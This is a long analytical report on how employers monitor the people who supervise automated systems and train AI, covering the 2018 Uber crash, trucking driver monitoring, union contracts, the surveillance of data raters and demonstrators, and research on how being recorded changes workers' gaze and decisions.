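The video showed where Vasquez was looking but not what she was looking at, because the bottom of the console was out of the camera's view. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet safety drivers used to log events. Using the tablet was part of her job, and it was just above where investigators believed a phone could have stood. But its log showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes. Police also obtained streaming records showing that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

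The NTSB concluded that she had been distracted by her phone. Ordinary video was enough because the other records were so clear. Without them, the case would have depended on whether she was looking at a tablet or at something slightly below it. An eye tracker in a moving car could easily get that wrong, and a safety driver who had been using the tablet would need its log to prove it.

### One driver in court

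In March 2019, a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but urged police to investigate Vasquez further (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020 (Shepardson, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023), and the in-cab video became part of the evidence against her. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation and ordered her to compensate any victims for their financial losses (Maricopa County Superior Court, *Sentencing Order*, 2023). Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide how much the video proved.

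The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and said she would probably have had time to avoid it or reduce its force if she had been watching. But it also said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of safety drivers and a failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works.

Uber's engineers had designed the software so that it would not brake hard to soften a collision it could no longer avoid. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking was off whenever the self-driving system was on. Volvo, which built the car, later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path and found that this braking would have avoided hitting her in 17 of them. Uber had also recently cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. A camera pointed at the driver records none of these decisions, so it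 is likely to produce better evidence against the driver than against the employer, even when both contributed to a crash.

Uber had the inward-facing video, but managers checked it infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 safety drivers who had broken the rule against using phones. They retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's video before the crash, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

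### The case for an alert

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that monitored the driver's attention. If the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who examined the video. Uber told the NTSB that it used the system for coaching.

A rough calculation suggests that a chime might have saved Herzberg. Suppose one had sounded three seconds into Vasquez's last look down. The car was then about 58 metres from the point of impact, travelling at about 20 metres a second. Police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared. For a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, the distance needed to stop is

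speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking) = 20 × 1.5 + 20² / (2 × 9) ≈ 52 m

The car would have stopped about six metres short of the pedestrian. If the driver had needed two seconds to react, the car would still have hit her, but at around 30 km/h instead of 63. The margin is narrow, and Uber's new system may have waited longer than three seconds before sounding an alarm. But Vasquez had been looking down throughout the trip, including for 26.5 seconds more than 20 minutes before the crash. Even a slow alarm would have sounded during that look, and a supervisor who received the report could have stopped the drive.

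This strongly supports monitoring safety drivers but gives less reason to keep recordings of them, because the chime works without stored video and the supervisor's report needs at most a short clip.

### How developers monitor their test drivers

Self-driving truck developers have also adopted this kind of monitoring. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) studied it in a July 2024 chapter of its *ADS Trucking CONOPS Final Report*, which the US Department of Transportation funded to give trucking companies practical guidance on automated trucks. Monitoring test drivers is one of the guidance's eight main topics, along with others such as inspection and insurance.

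All three developers the researchers interviewed used driver state monitoring. They said the barriers included false alarms and safety drivers' unease about inward-facing cameras. Three of the seven vendors of monitoring systems named privacy law as a barrier. These numbers are small, and the researchers heard about the unease from the drivers' employers. Drivers who are afraid of losing their jobs may not tell their employers about it, and employers may play it down.

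The researchers also tried out a monitoring system. During a 90-minute port drive, it gave 89 alerts for distraction and 39 for microsleeps (involuntary sleep lasting a few seconds), or one alert every 42 seconds on average. If only a tenth of the microsleep alerts were correct, the driver fell asleep about four times and should not have been at the wheel. If almost all were wrong, the system was close to useless in those conditions.

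Nobody could check whether the 39 apparent microsleeps were real, because the researchers had kept no video of the cab, for privacy reasons. This protected the driver from having strangers study their face, but it also left them without footage that might have contradicted the record. An employer who received such a record might send the driver for a medical examination.

A short clip around each alert would have been enough to check the alerts. At ten seconds each, clips for all 128 alerts would total about 21 minutes, less than a quarter of the drive. But they would still show the driver's face, and at the moments when the driver looked worst.

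VTTI also tested monitoring on a track, with two drivers. A sample that small can show that a system works at all, but not that it works for a whole workforce. If a system failed on one driver in five, a test of two randomly chosen drivers would miss the problem 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). The tests of the Neon glasses showed that differences of this size between people are realistic.

False alarms probably explain part of safety drivers' unease about being recorded. Their job requires them to check mirrors, watch people on the pavement and read a tablet, and software designed for ordinary drivers may classify all of this as distraction. An attentive safety driver could therefore set off more alerts than one who stares straight ahead without paying attention.

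### The UPS contract

Safety drivers could try to limit such monitoring through a union, as UPS delivery drivers have done. Their union, the Teamsters, reached a tentative agreement with UPS in 2023 that was to run until 2028. According to the union's summary, the agreement stops UPS from installing driver-facing cameras and requires the company to prove that such cameras are disabled. UPS may use driver-facing sensors only to train new drivers. It may not use them for discipline, or rely on them alone to disqualify someone during the probationary period. Road-facing cameras can stay, but UPS can't use their data for discipline.

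Teamsters for Democratic Union's *Outward Cameras and In-Cab Sensors*, written after the contract took effect, adds that the contract also bans audio and video recording in the cab. Such a contract would rule out most of the recording that engineers want from safety drivers, because a dashboard camera that films the driver's eyes is a driver-facing camera and a microphone that records the reason for a takeover is recording cab audio.

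A tracker that stored gaze coordinates and no images might count as a sensor. Even then, the company could use it only to train new drivers, not to train a driving model, so it would have to go back to the union to negotiate an exception. The union might agree if the company offered to record only takeovers and to keep the files away from managers, but it would want a way to check that the company had kept its promise.

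The summary also describes a more general rule that UPS may not discipline anyone "based solely on technology". Because the rule says "solely", a manager could presumably still use an alert to decide which driver to watch in person, then act on seeing a phone in the driver's hand.

### The dispute over the sensors

Disputes over monitoring at UPS continued after the ban on cameras. Teamsters for a Democratic Union, a group within the union that often opposes its leadership, says managers in some areas have called drivers into the office over alerts from in-cab sensors. The sensors may detect distracted driving, but according to the group, the contract forbids UPS to use them to identify, coach or counsel drivers, except during initial training or a 30-day qualifying period. The group urges affected drivers to file grievances.

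The group gives no figures and has an interest in showing that the contract needs defending. Its account is still plausible because it involves the kind of reuse that drivers fear most. The account also shows the limits of a rule against recording images. The group reports that Lytx, which makes the sensors, has confirmed that they record neither audio nor video, but if managers are questioning drivers about alerts, a record of the alerts must still be reaching them.

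Like the driver in VTTI's port drive, these drivers would have no video to show that they were checking a mirror when a sensor flagged them for looking away. A ban on cameras protects them from being watched all day, but it makes an individual alert harder to challenge. Under the contract, they can instead argue that the manager should not have raised the alert at all, but this defence works only if they have a union representative willing to use it.

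UPS described the equipment earlier, while it was testing the devices at four centres in Texas and Oklahoma under a previous contract. According to FreightWaves' *UPS testing of telematics tools draws ire of union dissident group*, the company said the in-cab sensor monitored driving habits and sounded an alert so that the driver could correct them. The sensor could not record video or audio. The outward-facing camera recorded video for use in accident claims and to raise awareness of safe driving. UPS said the purpose was to keep its staff and the public safe. Its statement does not address the later complaint that managers were using the alerts against drivers.

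The union's leaders at the time said UPS had assured them that the devices were not recording video or audio, and they asked local officials to report any evidence to the contrary. Ken Paff, an organiser for the dissident group, called this response weak. He argued that UPS had a long history of using vehicle data to harass drivers, and that the union should act before managers switched on all of the devices' features.

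The two sides disagreed partly about whether to trust a promise or the hardware. A driver can't tell by looking at a black box whether it can't record or is just set not to. Paff's worry about hidden features goes away if the box can't record, but a software update could change a setting overnight. A self-driving company would have more trouble than UPS reassuring its drivers, because its test cars are full of cameras and computers and it updates their software all the time.

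Other transport unions have been more conciliatory. At a House hearing on vehicle automation, a congresswoman asked how to balance truck drivers' privacy with the large amounts of image data that automated vehicles need. FreightWaves' *Lawmakers raise driver privacy concerns on Capitol Hill* reported that Greg Regan, president of the AFL-CIO labour federation's transport department, pointed to aviation as a model for balancing privacy with safety monitoring. Pilots have long worked with a microphone in the cockpit. Regan was therefore asking for rules on monitoring rather than a ban.

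The aviation model may suit safety drivers better than delivery drivers. Like pilots, safety drivers supervise an automated system that can kill people if they miss something, and investigators have good reason to find out what the drivers saw and said. But cockpit recordings are mainly for investigating accidents. Engineers who train a driving model want to study thousands of ordinary interventions, which means many more people would handle the recordings, and for much longer.

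### What drivers might gain

Supporters of in-cab cameras often say that video clears drivers who have done nothing wrong. This could matter to safety drivers. According to the NTSB's report, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, and 25 of those were rear-end crashes.

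Road-facing cameras could clear the safety driver in most of these cases because they show who hit whom. A recording of the driver would help mainly when someone claims that the test car braked for no reason. If the driver braked because a pedestrian seemed about to cross, a gaze record or a remark recorded at the time would support their account. Chu and colleagues spoke to safety drivers whose cars drove so cautiously that other vehicles were liable to hit them from behind. One said that drivers had to pay close attention to the rear of the car, and a gaze record could show that they had done so.

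Such cases do not seem to have persuaded many drivers. In 2023 the American Transportation Research Institute published a survey in which truck drivers who already worked with driver-facing cameras gave them an average approval score of only about 2 out of 10. The institute is the trucking industry's own research body, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the drivers' dislike. Safety drivers may mind less, because some truck drivers spend days at a time in their cabs and sleep there, while safety drivers go home after a shift and know when they take the job that the car records almost everything around it. But they may mind more if they think the recordings could help to build a system that replaces them. Several of the Chinese drivers already expected the job to disappear, and one wanted the technology to improve enough to make the work easier but not enough to end it.

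A company could learn more about whether its safety drivers accept eye tracking by offering them a choice than by surveying them. It could let them choose between a car with an eye tracker and a car without one, at the same pay and with a written promise not to use the recordings for discipline. The number who chose the eye tracker would be a fair measure of acceptance and would also show whether the drivers believed the promise.

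### Remote operators

As companies take safety drivers out of their cars, some of the supervision moves to an office. Remote assistance operators advise a driverless car when it is unsure how to proceed. Waymo had about 70 of them on duty at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles (Waymo, 2026). Like raters, they sit at a screen, so they are cheap to record.

Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about these operators that month, including how the companies monitor them and deal with distraction. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, covers licences, overseas staff and communication delays, and criticises all seven for refusing to disclose how often their operators step in. It does not describe how the companies monitor the operators.

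In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the self-driving truck company Aurora says it starts recording as soon as an operator opens the remote assistance software, and links each session to the operator's user ID. It says it monitors the sessions to improve its product and reviews them to update its internal policies. Separately, it uses performance metrics to understand how efficiently the operators work. They work 12-hour shifts in a room where the company limits personal devices and irrelevant conversation.

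Interiano mentions no cameras or eye trackers pointed at the operators. But Aurora already records each session with the operator's identity attached, and keeps separate figures on how well that person performs. A webcam would add a rough record of where the operator was looking. Aurora says it does not retaliate against staff who report fatigue or safety concerns, which would protect an operator who admits to being tired. The letter contains no similar promise about what the session recordings might reveal.

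May Mobility, another self-driving company, described a simpler approach in its own letter. Before each shift, its operators answer questions about whether they are rested and sober, and a manager assesses whether they are fit to work. This is much less intrusive than a camera, but it can't detect when someone who started the shift alert is struggling to stay awake six hours later.

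## How are raters and paid demonstrators already monitored?

Raters, like remote operators, work at a screen, so software alone can record a good deal about them. Several large employers of raters already log keystrokes, capture the screen or check workers' faces, and some cut pay or dismiss people based on the results. Outside research studies, no reliable report describes an employer tracking raters' gaze. A company that started would be adding gaze tracking to these systems, and its raters would probably judge it by how the company had used the earlier monitoring.

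### Tesla's labellers in Buffalo

Tesla employs people in Buffalo, New York, to label video from its cars for training its driver-assistance software. Almost a thousand people did this work there in early 2023, according to Electrek.

Current and former members of Tesla's labelling team, who earned about $20 an hour, told Business Insider in 2024 how they were monitored, and Futurism summarised their accounts. A program called HuMans measured how long they spent on each clip, and slow workers could be put on a performance improvement plan. Another, Flide Time, logged their keystrokes and how long they had the labelling software open. Seventeen workers said they had to log a minimum of 5 to 7.5 hours per shift. Six said that falling even five minutes short could lead to disciplinary action, and that three misses in six months meant dismissal. Surveillance cameras also covered the site, according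 to VCPost's *Tesla Annotators Get ‘Intimate View of Driver’s Daily Life’* (2024).

Keystrokes are a poor measure of this kind of work. One employee said that labelling some clips correctly meant leaving the program to look up traffic laws or Tesla's policies. Flide Time counted this as not working and alerted a supervisor. Al-Sibai writes in *Tesla Autopilot Worker Horrified by What Job Actually Entails* that the employee had been called into meetings after 15 minutes without a click. An eye tracker could have shown that the employee was reading, so some workers might prefer it to a keystroke counter. But it would also let supervisors measure how long someone looked away from the screen.

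An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Tesla AI Surveillance Sparks Labor Rights Concerns Among Autopilot Data Workers*, is probably wrong that HuMans also tracks eye movements and audio. The OECD labels the text as AI-generated, and part of the entry is about an unrelated design application for Tesla's Robotaxi. Neither of Futurism's accounts of the interviews mentions eye tracking or audio.

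Some of Tesla's Buffalo workers tried to form a union in February 2023. They said the tracking of keystrokes and task times led people to avoid bathroom breaks. Tesla laid off dozens of people on the team that same month. It denied dismissing anyone for organising and said those laid off had performed poorly. Its evidence of poor performance would presumably include data from this tracking.

### Screenshots, trackers and face checks

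Many people who rate chatbots work from home through online platforms. One of the largest is Outlier, run by Scale AI, which has more than 900,000 freelancers. The European privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria on 27 October, according to its announcement, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026).

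The complaints allege that up to 19 trackers run while people work, recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found it could turn the resulting file into a video replaying a whole work session, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Some of the trackers belong to TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, according to Rijo's *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026). Outlier's workers must also send identity documents and a video of their face to Persona, a verification company. The complaints call these checks invasive and object that Outlier repeats them without explanation.

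Scale rejected the allegations the next day. It said it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. It also said it doesn't sell contributors' data or use it to train customers' models, and that the checks prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and make sure people receive the right pay. No regulator had found wrongdoing by early November.

Scale's own documents confirm some of the monitoring. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a privacy policy that allows Scale to collect facial measurements and keep verification data for up to two years after a worker's last contact. In a separate notice from August 2026, Scale says that on some projects it captures the worker's screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. It deletes ordinary images after seven days and video after 90, with some exceptions. The images can include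 other tabs, notifications and information about other people. Scale can suspend an account or withhold pay after automated checks, in severe cases because of a single image.

At that rate, a six-hour day produces 360 images. The images would show which two answers a rater had on the screen, but not whether the rater read both. A gaze record could add that information. Scale says its screen-monitoring tool cannot record from the webcam or microphone, so Scale would need a different tool to track gaze.

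Scale publicly stresses that workers agree to its practices, but in its August notice it cites legitimate interests, not consent, as its legal basis for screen monitoring. Workers who refuse monitoring can stay on Outlier but cannot do paid sessions on projects that require it. For someone offered only monitored projects, refusing amounts to losing the work. A rater asked to accept gaze tracking might face the same choice, although EU platform-work law would limit what the company could do with the data.

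Mercor hires lawyers, doctors, writers and other professionals to produce and grade training data, and about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week. Mercor says it mainly uses Insightful, a program that tracks working time, takes a few screenshots an hour and processes "related signals". Mercor says the aim is to check that the hours are real and that the person it hired is doing the work. It can cut pay, remove people from projects or suspend their accounts for violations. It promises Insightful won't access private files unless the worker opens them while the timer is running. Since July 2026 Mercor has also blocked anyone who connects through a VPN, a common privacy tool that hides a user's location. It can pause the contract of a worker who uses one, and it grants no individual exceptions.

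For *You Could Be Next* (2026), Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data. Chris, who used to draft episodes of a television show, said Insightful tracked his time to the second. If he stopped typing for a few minutes, it prompted him to say whether he had been working. Mercor could deduct time that the program classed as unproductive. Worried about losing the job, he began switching Insightful off while he read instructions and working for free when a task took too long. Mimi, a screenwriter, was upset that she could not bill for time spent going to the toilet or stretching a sore back.

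Companies say they need such software to count hours accurately and to stop raters from using AI to do the work. One worker told Dzieza that she did use AI, switching Insightful off and asking chatbots for help after her time limit fell from eight hours per task to three and a half. Mercor's spokesperson said many of the complaints came from people who expected a full-time job when the work was project-based.

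Insightful says in its case study *Minimizing Work Fraud While Hyperscaling* that its software saves Mercor up to $9 million a week in fraud. Divided among 30,000 contractors, that is $300 each. Someone earning $21 an hour, the rate on one Mercor project, would have to bill about 14 false hours a week to reach that amount. Many contractors earn much more, but the figure still implies a lot of cheating, and it comes from the company that sells the software.

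Insightful also advertises uses that have little to do with fraud. Managers can see how the top 10% of contractors work and have everyone else copy them, and Mercor's AI lab clients get "visibility into what workers are doing". Gaze data would suit such uses well, since a manager could measure how the best raters read an answer and mark down anyone who read it differently.

| | Tesla in Buffalo | Outlier | Mercor |
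|---|---|---|---|
| Typing and clicks | Logged, according to workers | Logged, according to noyb's complaints, which Scale rejects | "Related signals"; workers describe prompts when they stop typing |
| Screen | Time spent on each clip | About one image a minute on some projects | A few screenshots an hour |
| Face | Office cameras | Video for identity checks | Video of the job interview |
| Voice | No reliable report | Screen-monitoring tool cannot record it | Audio of the job interview |
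| Gaze | No reliable report | No reliable report | No reliable report |

Voice recordings can also be the product. One aspiring screenwriter told Dzieza he was told to record himself asking a chatbot for a fitness plan while pots and pans clanged in the kitchen. Another worker listened to slowed-down clips of conversations and marked, to the millisecond, when each person started and stopped speaking. These workers were paid to record or listen to audio, whereas a microphone that recorded raters' reasons would be added to another job.

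### What hackers took from Mercor

People who want work from Mercor must first talk to an AI interviewer with their webcam on. Mercor keeps the video, the audio and a transcript. Mercor says it trains its own job-matching models on this data but does not sell the data or use it to train outside models. Workers can ask Mercor to delete the data, unless they have an active contract, a pending payment or an unanswered offer.

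In late March 2026, hackers broke into Mercor's systems through malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source tool. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), dated 25 June, told affected workers that someone had downloaded their personal information and offered them two years of free credit monitoring. A gang called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes. The samples it published included two videos that appeared to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* (Nolan, 2026).

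Mercor soon faced at least seven class-action lawsuits (Bindley, 2026, *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*). Hausfeld, the law firm behind one of them, says the stolen data may include recorded interviews, facial biometric data, identity documents and screenshots that Insightful took of people's own computers (*Mercor Data Breach*). Its complaint cites reports that about three of the four stolen terabytes were video and identity checks. Mercor denies the lawsuits' claims. It says that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that it has no evidence of fraudulent use (teiss, *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*).

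Both accounts of the size of the breach could be true. Nolan equates a terabyte with roughly 1,000 hours of video, so three terabytes would hold about 3,000 hours. If an interview lasts 20 minutes, that is 9,000 interviews, which would include thousands of faces and voices but only about 0.2% of Mercor's five million experts.

Credit monitoring can alert people when someone opens an account in their name. It does little for a person whose interview a gang has stolen, because people can't change their face or voice the way they change a password. An outsider could also use the named voices in the stolen interviews to try to identify speakers in anonymous recordings. A company that recorded overseers would hold far more of this material. Even without raw eye images, the illustrative fleet of 100 safety drivers would produce about 140 times as much data in a year as Lapsus$ claimed to have taken.

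Bussewitz (2026), in *As workplace surveillance grows*, reports that researchers at three American universities investigated some of the most common workplace monitoring programs. They found that the programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other details with hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it.

### People who wear cameras to train robots

Robot developers get first-person video of physical work from demonstrators, who perform tasks on camera for robots to learn from. Demonstrators are not overseers, because they don't judge or correct a machine, but the equipment is similar. Adding eye cameras to a head-mounted camera would make it a gaze recorder like the glasses Toyota's researchers used.

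Some demonstrators have no choice about being recorded. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a textile factory in Karur, southern India, where three men hand out cameras and smart glasses to the workers. Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons there, said it was the third time she had been required to wear one. She learned from the reporter that the video was meant to train robots to do her job. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said. She earns $90 a month, or less than 40 cents an hour, working six days a week from about nine to six.

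Other people are hired specifically to record themselves. Objectways, a company in Karur that sells first-person video to AI developers, has built a mock three-bedroom house where its staff film themselves doing chores such as chopping onions. For industrial tasks, young men with cameras on their heads hold robot claws and screw lids on and off bottles about 100 times. Objectways also pays Americans to film their own housework, because most clients for this footage are in the United States.

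Tesla employs "data collection operators" to show its humanoid robot, Optimus, how to move. Elon Musk and visiting investors sometimes watch them, and a former worker told Business Insider that it was like being a "lab rat under a microscope". The recordings then go to other workers. In a 2025 job advertisement, Tesla said workers in Draper, Utah, would label data from both its cars and its Optimus data collectors.

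Gig workers record on a much larger scale. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes Memories.ai, a San Francisco startup that pays people to record tasks. They can wear its 45-gram camera on the head, chest or wrist. The company says its network recorded more than a million hours of video in the first month of testing, nearly seven times what the illustrative fleet would record in a year. It aims to reach ten million by March 2027. It says its customers include robotics developers and three of the top five AI labs, which it declined to name. Its software describes what happens at each moment, so a customer can search for an action without watching the footage. The video may also show colleagues and passers-by, who are not paid and may not know that it is for sale.

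In China, too, the robotics industry is mobilising large numbers of people to collect data with sensors and head-mounted cameras (Zhou, 2026, *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings*).

A gig worker can turn down a recording task, or switch the camera off when a child walks into the kitchen. This freedom is limited if they need the money, but at least they know they are selling a recording. To avoid being recorded, Kirubakaran would have had to refuse her employer of ten years, and she says this is the only job she knows how to do. Safety drivers and raters would be in a position closer to hers, because the recording would be added to a job they already depend on. An employer could let them refuse, explain the purpose of the recording, and pay extra for recorded shifts.

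Recording is also riskier for overseers than for most demonstrators, because a record of their gaze and spoken reasons can be used against them after a mistake, while a video of someone packing aprons mostly shows how their hands move.

### Training a replacement

Katie Williams, a video editor who captions and rates clips for Mercor, joked that she was "training AI to take my job someday", according to Futurism. AI has already affected the work of some raters. Chris started working for Mercor after the makers of his television show began drafting episodes with ChatGPT. A linguist told Dzieza that he had spent a year writing grading criteria for questions that AI models got wrong. As the models improved, he could find fewer such questions. The project ended, and five months later he was still out of work.

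Better privacy protection can't resolve this fear. If a worker is worried about who will see a recording, a company can blur faces, remove names and delete the files. But a nameless video of Kirubakaran's hands can still help teach a robot to pack aprons, and deleting the video after training does not remove the skill from the robot. Her objection would then be about pay and whether she has any say in how the company uses her skill.

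Recording gaze and speech could make this worse. An experienced driver knows which parked van to watch, and a lawyer knows which sentence in an answer looks suspicious. Developers hope to capture this knowledge, but it may also be the part of these workers' skill that keeps them employed.

The threat to jobs is less immediate in Karur than the headlines suggest. Astha Kapoor, who studies the effects of technology at the Aapti Institute, calls the filming there exploitation, but says employing people costs less than running robots. Objectways' chief executive agrees about the cost and says his Indian clients want robots for jobs they can't fill, such as dusting solar panels in remote areas. Workers in countries with higher wages may have more reason to worry about the same footage.

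Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, told Dzieza that workers may need union-like organisations that own training data collectively, so that companies can't play workers off against each other. Raters would find it hard to form such organisations. Their contracts often forbid them to discuss their projects even with colleagues, and Glenn Danas, a lawyer who is suing Mercor, notes that data companies can recruit elsewhere. Safety drivers have more bargaining power, because a company that tests cars in Munich needs drivers there.

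Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, told Bussewitz that intrusive data collection tends to be tested on the workers with the least power. If this holds for gaze recording, employers will probably start with raters, who are also cheaper to record than drivers.

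## Does being watched change the data, and who supplies it?

Even if an employer records every minute of a driver's gaze, the data may be misleading. People may look at different things when they know an eye tracker is recording them, an effect researchers call reactivity. Others may refuse to wear one, so the recordings come only from those who agreed.

### A calendar on the wall

In 2011 the psychologists Evan Risko and Alan Kingstone had 24 students do a computer task alone in a room with a swimsuit calendar on the wall. Half of them wore an eye tracker, and a hidden camera filmed the rest. *Eye tracker as an implied social presence* (Wong and Stephen, 2019) reports that the students with the tracker were less likely to look at the calendar. Risko and Kingstone then repeated the experiment and told some wearers that the tracker was off. These students behaved much like students without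 one, so the effect came from believing they were being recorded rather than from wearing the device.

In *Wearable computing*, Nasiopoulos, Risko and colleagues (2014) ran a longer version with 82 people to find out how long the effect lasts. Everyone spent five minutes walking around a building and counting coloured squares on the walls. They then did a six-minute computer task and waited alone for another minute near the calendar. The groups differed in when they put on the tracker and when they last calibrated it.

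| Group | Time between last calibration and the final minute | Looked at the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| No eye tracker | – | 85% |
| Put on the tracker after the walk | About 6 minutes | 45% |
| Wore the tracker from the start | At least 11 minutes | 80% |
| Wore it from the start, recalibrated after the walk | About 6 minutes | 45% |

The effect had almost disappeared in people who had worn the tracker on the walk, but a single recalibration brought it back in full. Apparently they had stopped thinking about the tracker but still cared about it. However, each group had only about 20 people, so the true difference between the groups could be 20 points or more, even though the measured difference was only 5 points (80% versus 85%).

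Calibration makes gaze data more accurate, but it also reminds people that they are being recorded. Suppose each calibration puts a driver on their best behaviour for ten minutes. With two calibrations a day, this would affect about 6% of a six-hour shift, and the company could discard those minutes. If it recalibrated every 15 minutes, as Zhang and colleagues did for *Atari-HEAD*, the effect would cover two-thirds of the recording. Alerts from driver state monitoring may also remind drivers of the recording, and in VTTI's port drive they came every 42 seconds on average.

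Nasiopoulos and colleagues advise researchers not to draw participants' attention to the eye tracker. An employer who took this advice would get more natural data, but drivers who forget they are being recorded are the most likely to say something private.

### Faces, bodies and bouncing balls

Wong and Stephen found no sign that the effect faded over a session of about 30 minutes. They showed 63 students in Malaysia videos of people and objects on a monitor with a built-in eye tracker. Two webcams disguised as eye trackers stood on top of the monitor, and the experimenters could switch their lights on or off. Half the students believed these cameras were tracking their eyes, and the other half believed nothing was.

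Students who thought the cameras were on spent less time looking at people's bodies and more time on their faces. With women's faces, they spent less time on the eyes and more on the mouth. Wong and Stephen suggest that the students were following social norms, such as the East Asian norm against prolonged eye contact. The differences were small, and several only just reached statistical significance.

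The effect may have lasted because the lights stayed on in front of the students throughout, whereas the people in the calendar experiment were walking around looking for coloured squares. If so, a dashboard tracker with a visible light would affect drivers for longer than a pair of glasses would.

The students' beliefs made no measurable difference to how they looked at objects, such as a bouncing ball or a departing aeroplane, or to how well they later recognised faces. Both groups were about 85% correct. Drivers have little reason to be embarrassed about looking at a van or a traffic light, so much of their gaze data may also be unaffected. In the braking example, however, the hidden cue is a look from a pedestrian. A driver who feels watched might glance away from a woman at the kerb sooner than usual, notice her from the corner of the eye and brake anyway. The gaze record would then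 lack the cue it was meant to capture.

It may also matter who will see the recording. *Implying social interaction and its influence on gaze behavior to the eyes* describes an experiment by Gobel and colleagues in which people watched videos of faces. When they believed that a webcam was filming them and that the people in the videos would later watch the footage, they looked less at the eyes of high-ranking people but no less at the eyes of low-ranking people. A driver may similarly be more careful if the recording goes to a manager than if it goes to an engineer in another city.

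People may look differently when watched without deciding differently. Nasiopoulos's 2020 thesis, *Examining the effects of real and implied social presence*, which was based on seven studies and 502 people, examined purchases as well as looking. An observer's presence affected the two differently, and its effect on looking was a poor guide to its effect on buying. Even good evidence that drivers look differently when recorded would therefore not show whether they also brake differently.

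### What monitoring does to work

There is much more research on the effects of other workplace monitoring, such as software that measures output and supervisors who listen to calls. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined results from 70 samples of people. It expressed each effect as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when monitoring and the outcome are unrelated.

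| Outcome | Samples | r | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These effects are small. If an employer monitored half its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54% of the monitored workers had above-average stress, compared with 46% of the others. On average, performance would not improve.

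The effects behind these averages vary widely by kind of monitoring. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 when the system gave workers feedback on their performance and −0.02 when it did not. Job satisfaction fell most when monitoring came with feedback (−0.31) or performance targets (−0.25). A gaze recorder that only stores data for engineers might cause little stress, while one that scores drivers' attention and shows them the result could cause a good deal. The studies may have differed in other ways, so this is only a rough guide.

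Laboratory experiments found no link between monitoring and stress, while studies in real workplaces found a correlation of 0.16. A laboratory can't easily recreate the fear of losing a job; in one experiment, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. But most of the workplace studies only compared monitored workers with unmonitored ones or asked people how closely their employer monitored them, so some of the difference could arise because employers monitor stressful jobs more. Similarly, employers may install monitoring where people already misbehave, which could explain some of its link with counterproductive behaviour.

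Ravid, White and colleagues (2020) found a somewhat higher correlation between monitoring and stress in an earlier analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*. It was 0.19 after correcting for unreliable measurements. Monitored people also felt that they had less privacy (0.34), although this figure comes from only four samples.

### What overseers might do differently

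None of these gaze experiments involved people supervising an AI system, so what follows is inference. Drivers who know that someone may review their gaze would probably look where they think the reviewer expects. They might check the mirrors more often than they need to, or keep their eyes on the road when they would learn more by glancing at the pavement. Raters might look at both answers long enough to seem careful, even if they had already decided which one to choose.

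Recording could also change when drivers intervene. A driver who sees a possible problem has to weigh the cost of taking over needlessly, N, against the cost of taking over too late, L. If p is the chance that the car will fail to cope on its own, it makes sense to take over when

p > N / (N + L)

Suppose a late takeover is nine times as bad for the driver as a needless one. The driver should then take over once the chance of trouble exceeds 10%. If a gaze record makes blame more likely, so that a late takeover becomes 19 times as bad, the threshold falls to 5%. The driver would then intervene in many situations they used to leave to the car, and a model trained on these interventions could learn to be more timid.

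Recorded drivers might also wait longer before taking over if their company counts needless takeovers against them, which would increase N. In either case, the interventions would partly reflect the company's disciplinary policy, and the recording could not distinguish the policy's influence from the driver's judgement of the traffic.

Spoken reasons are probably easier to distort than gaze, because people choose their words. A driver who had been daydreaming and got a fright might find it safer to say "the pedestrian looked ready to step out." A driver who reacted to a pedestrian's glance might leave that out and say "he was close to the kerb," which is easier to defend and which the video will confirm. Engineers would then learn only what the camera already shows, and would miss the glance.

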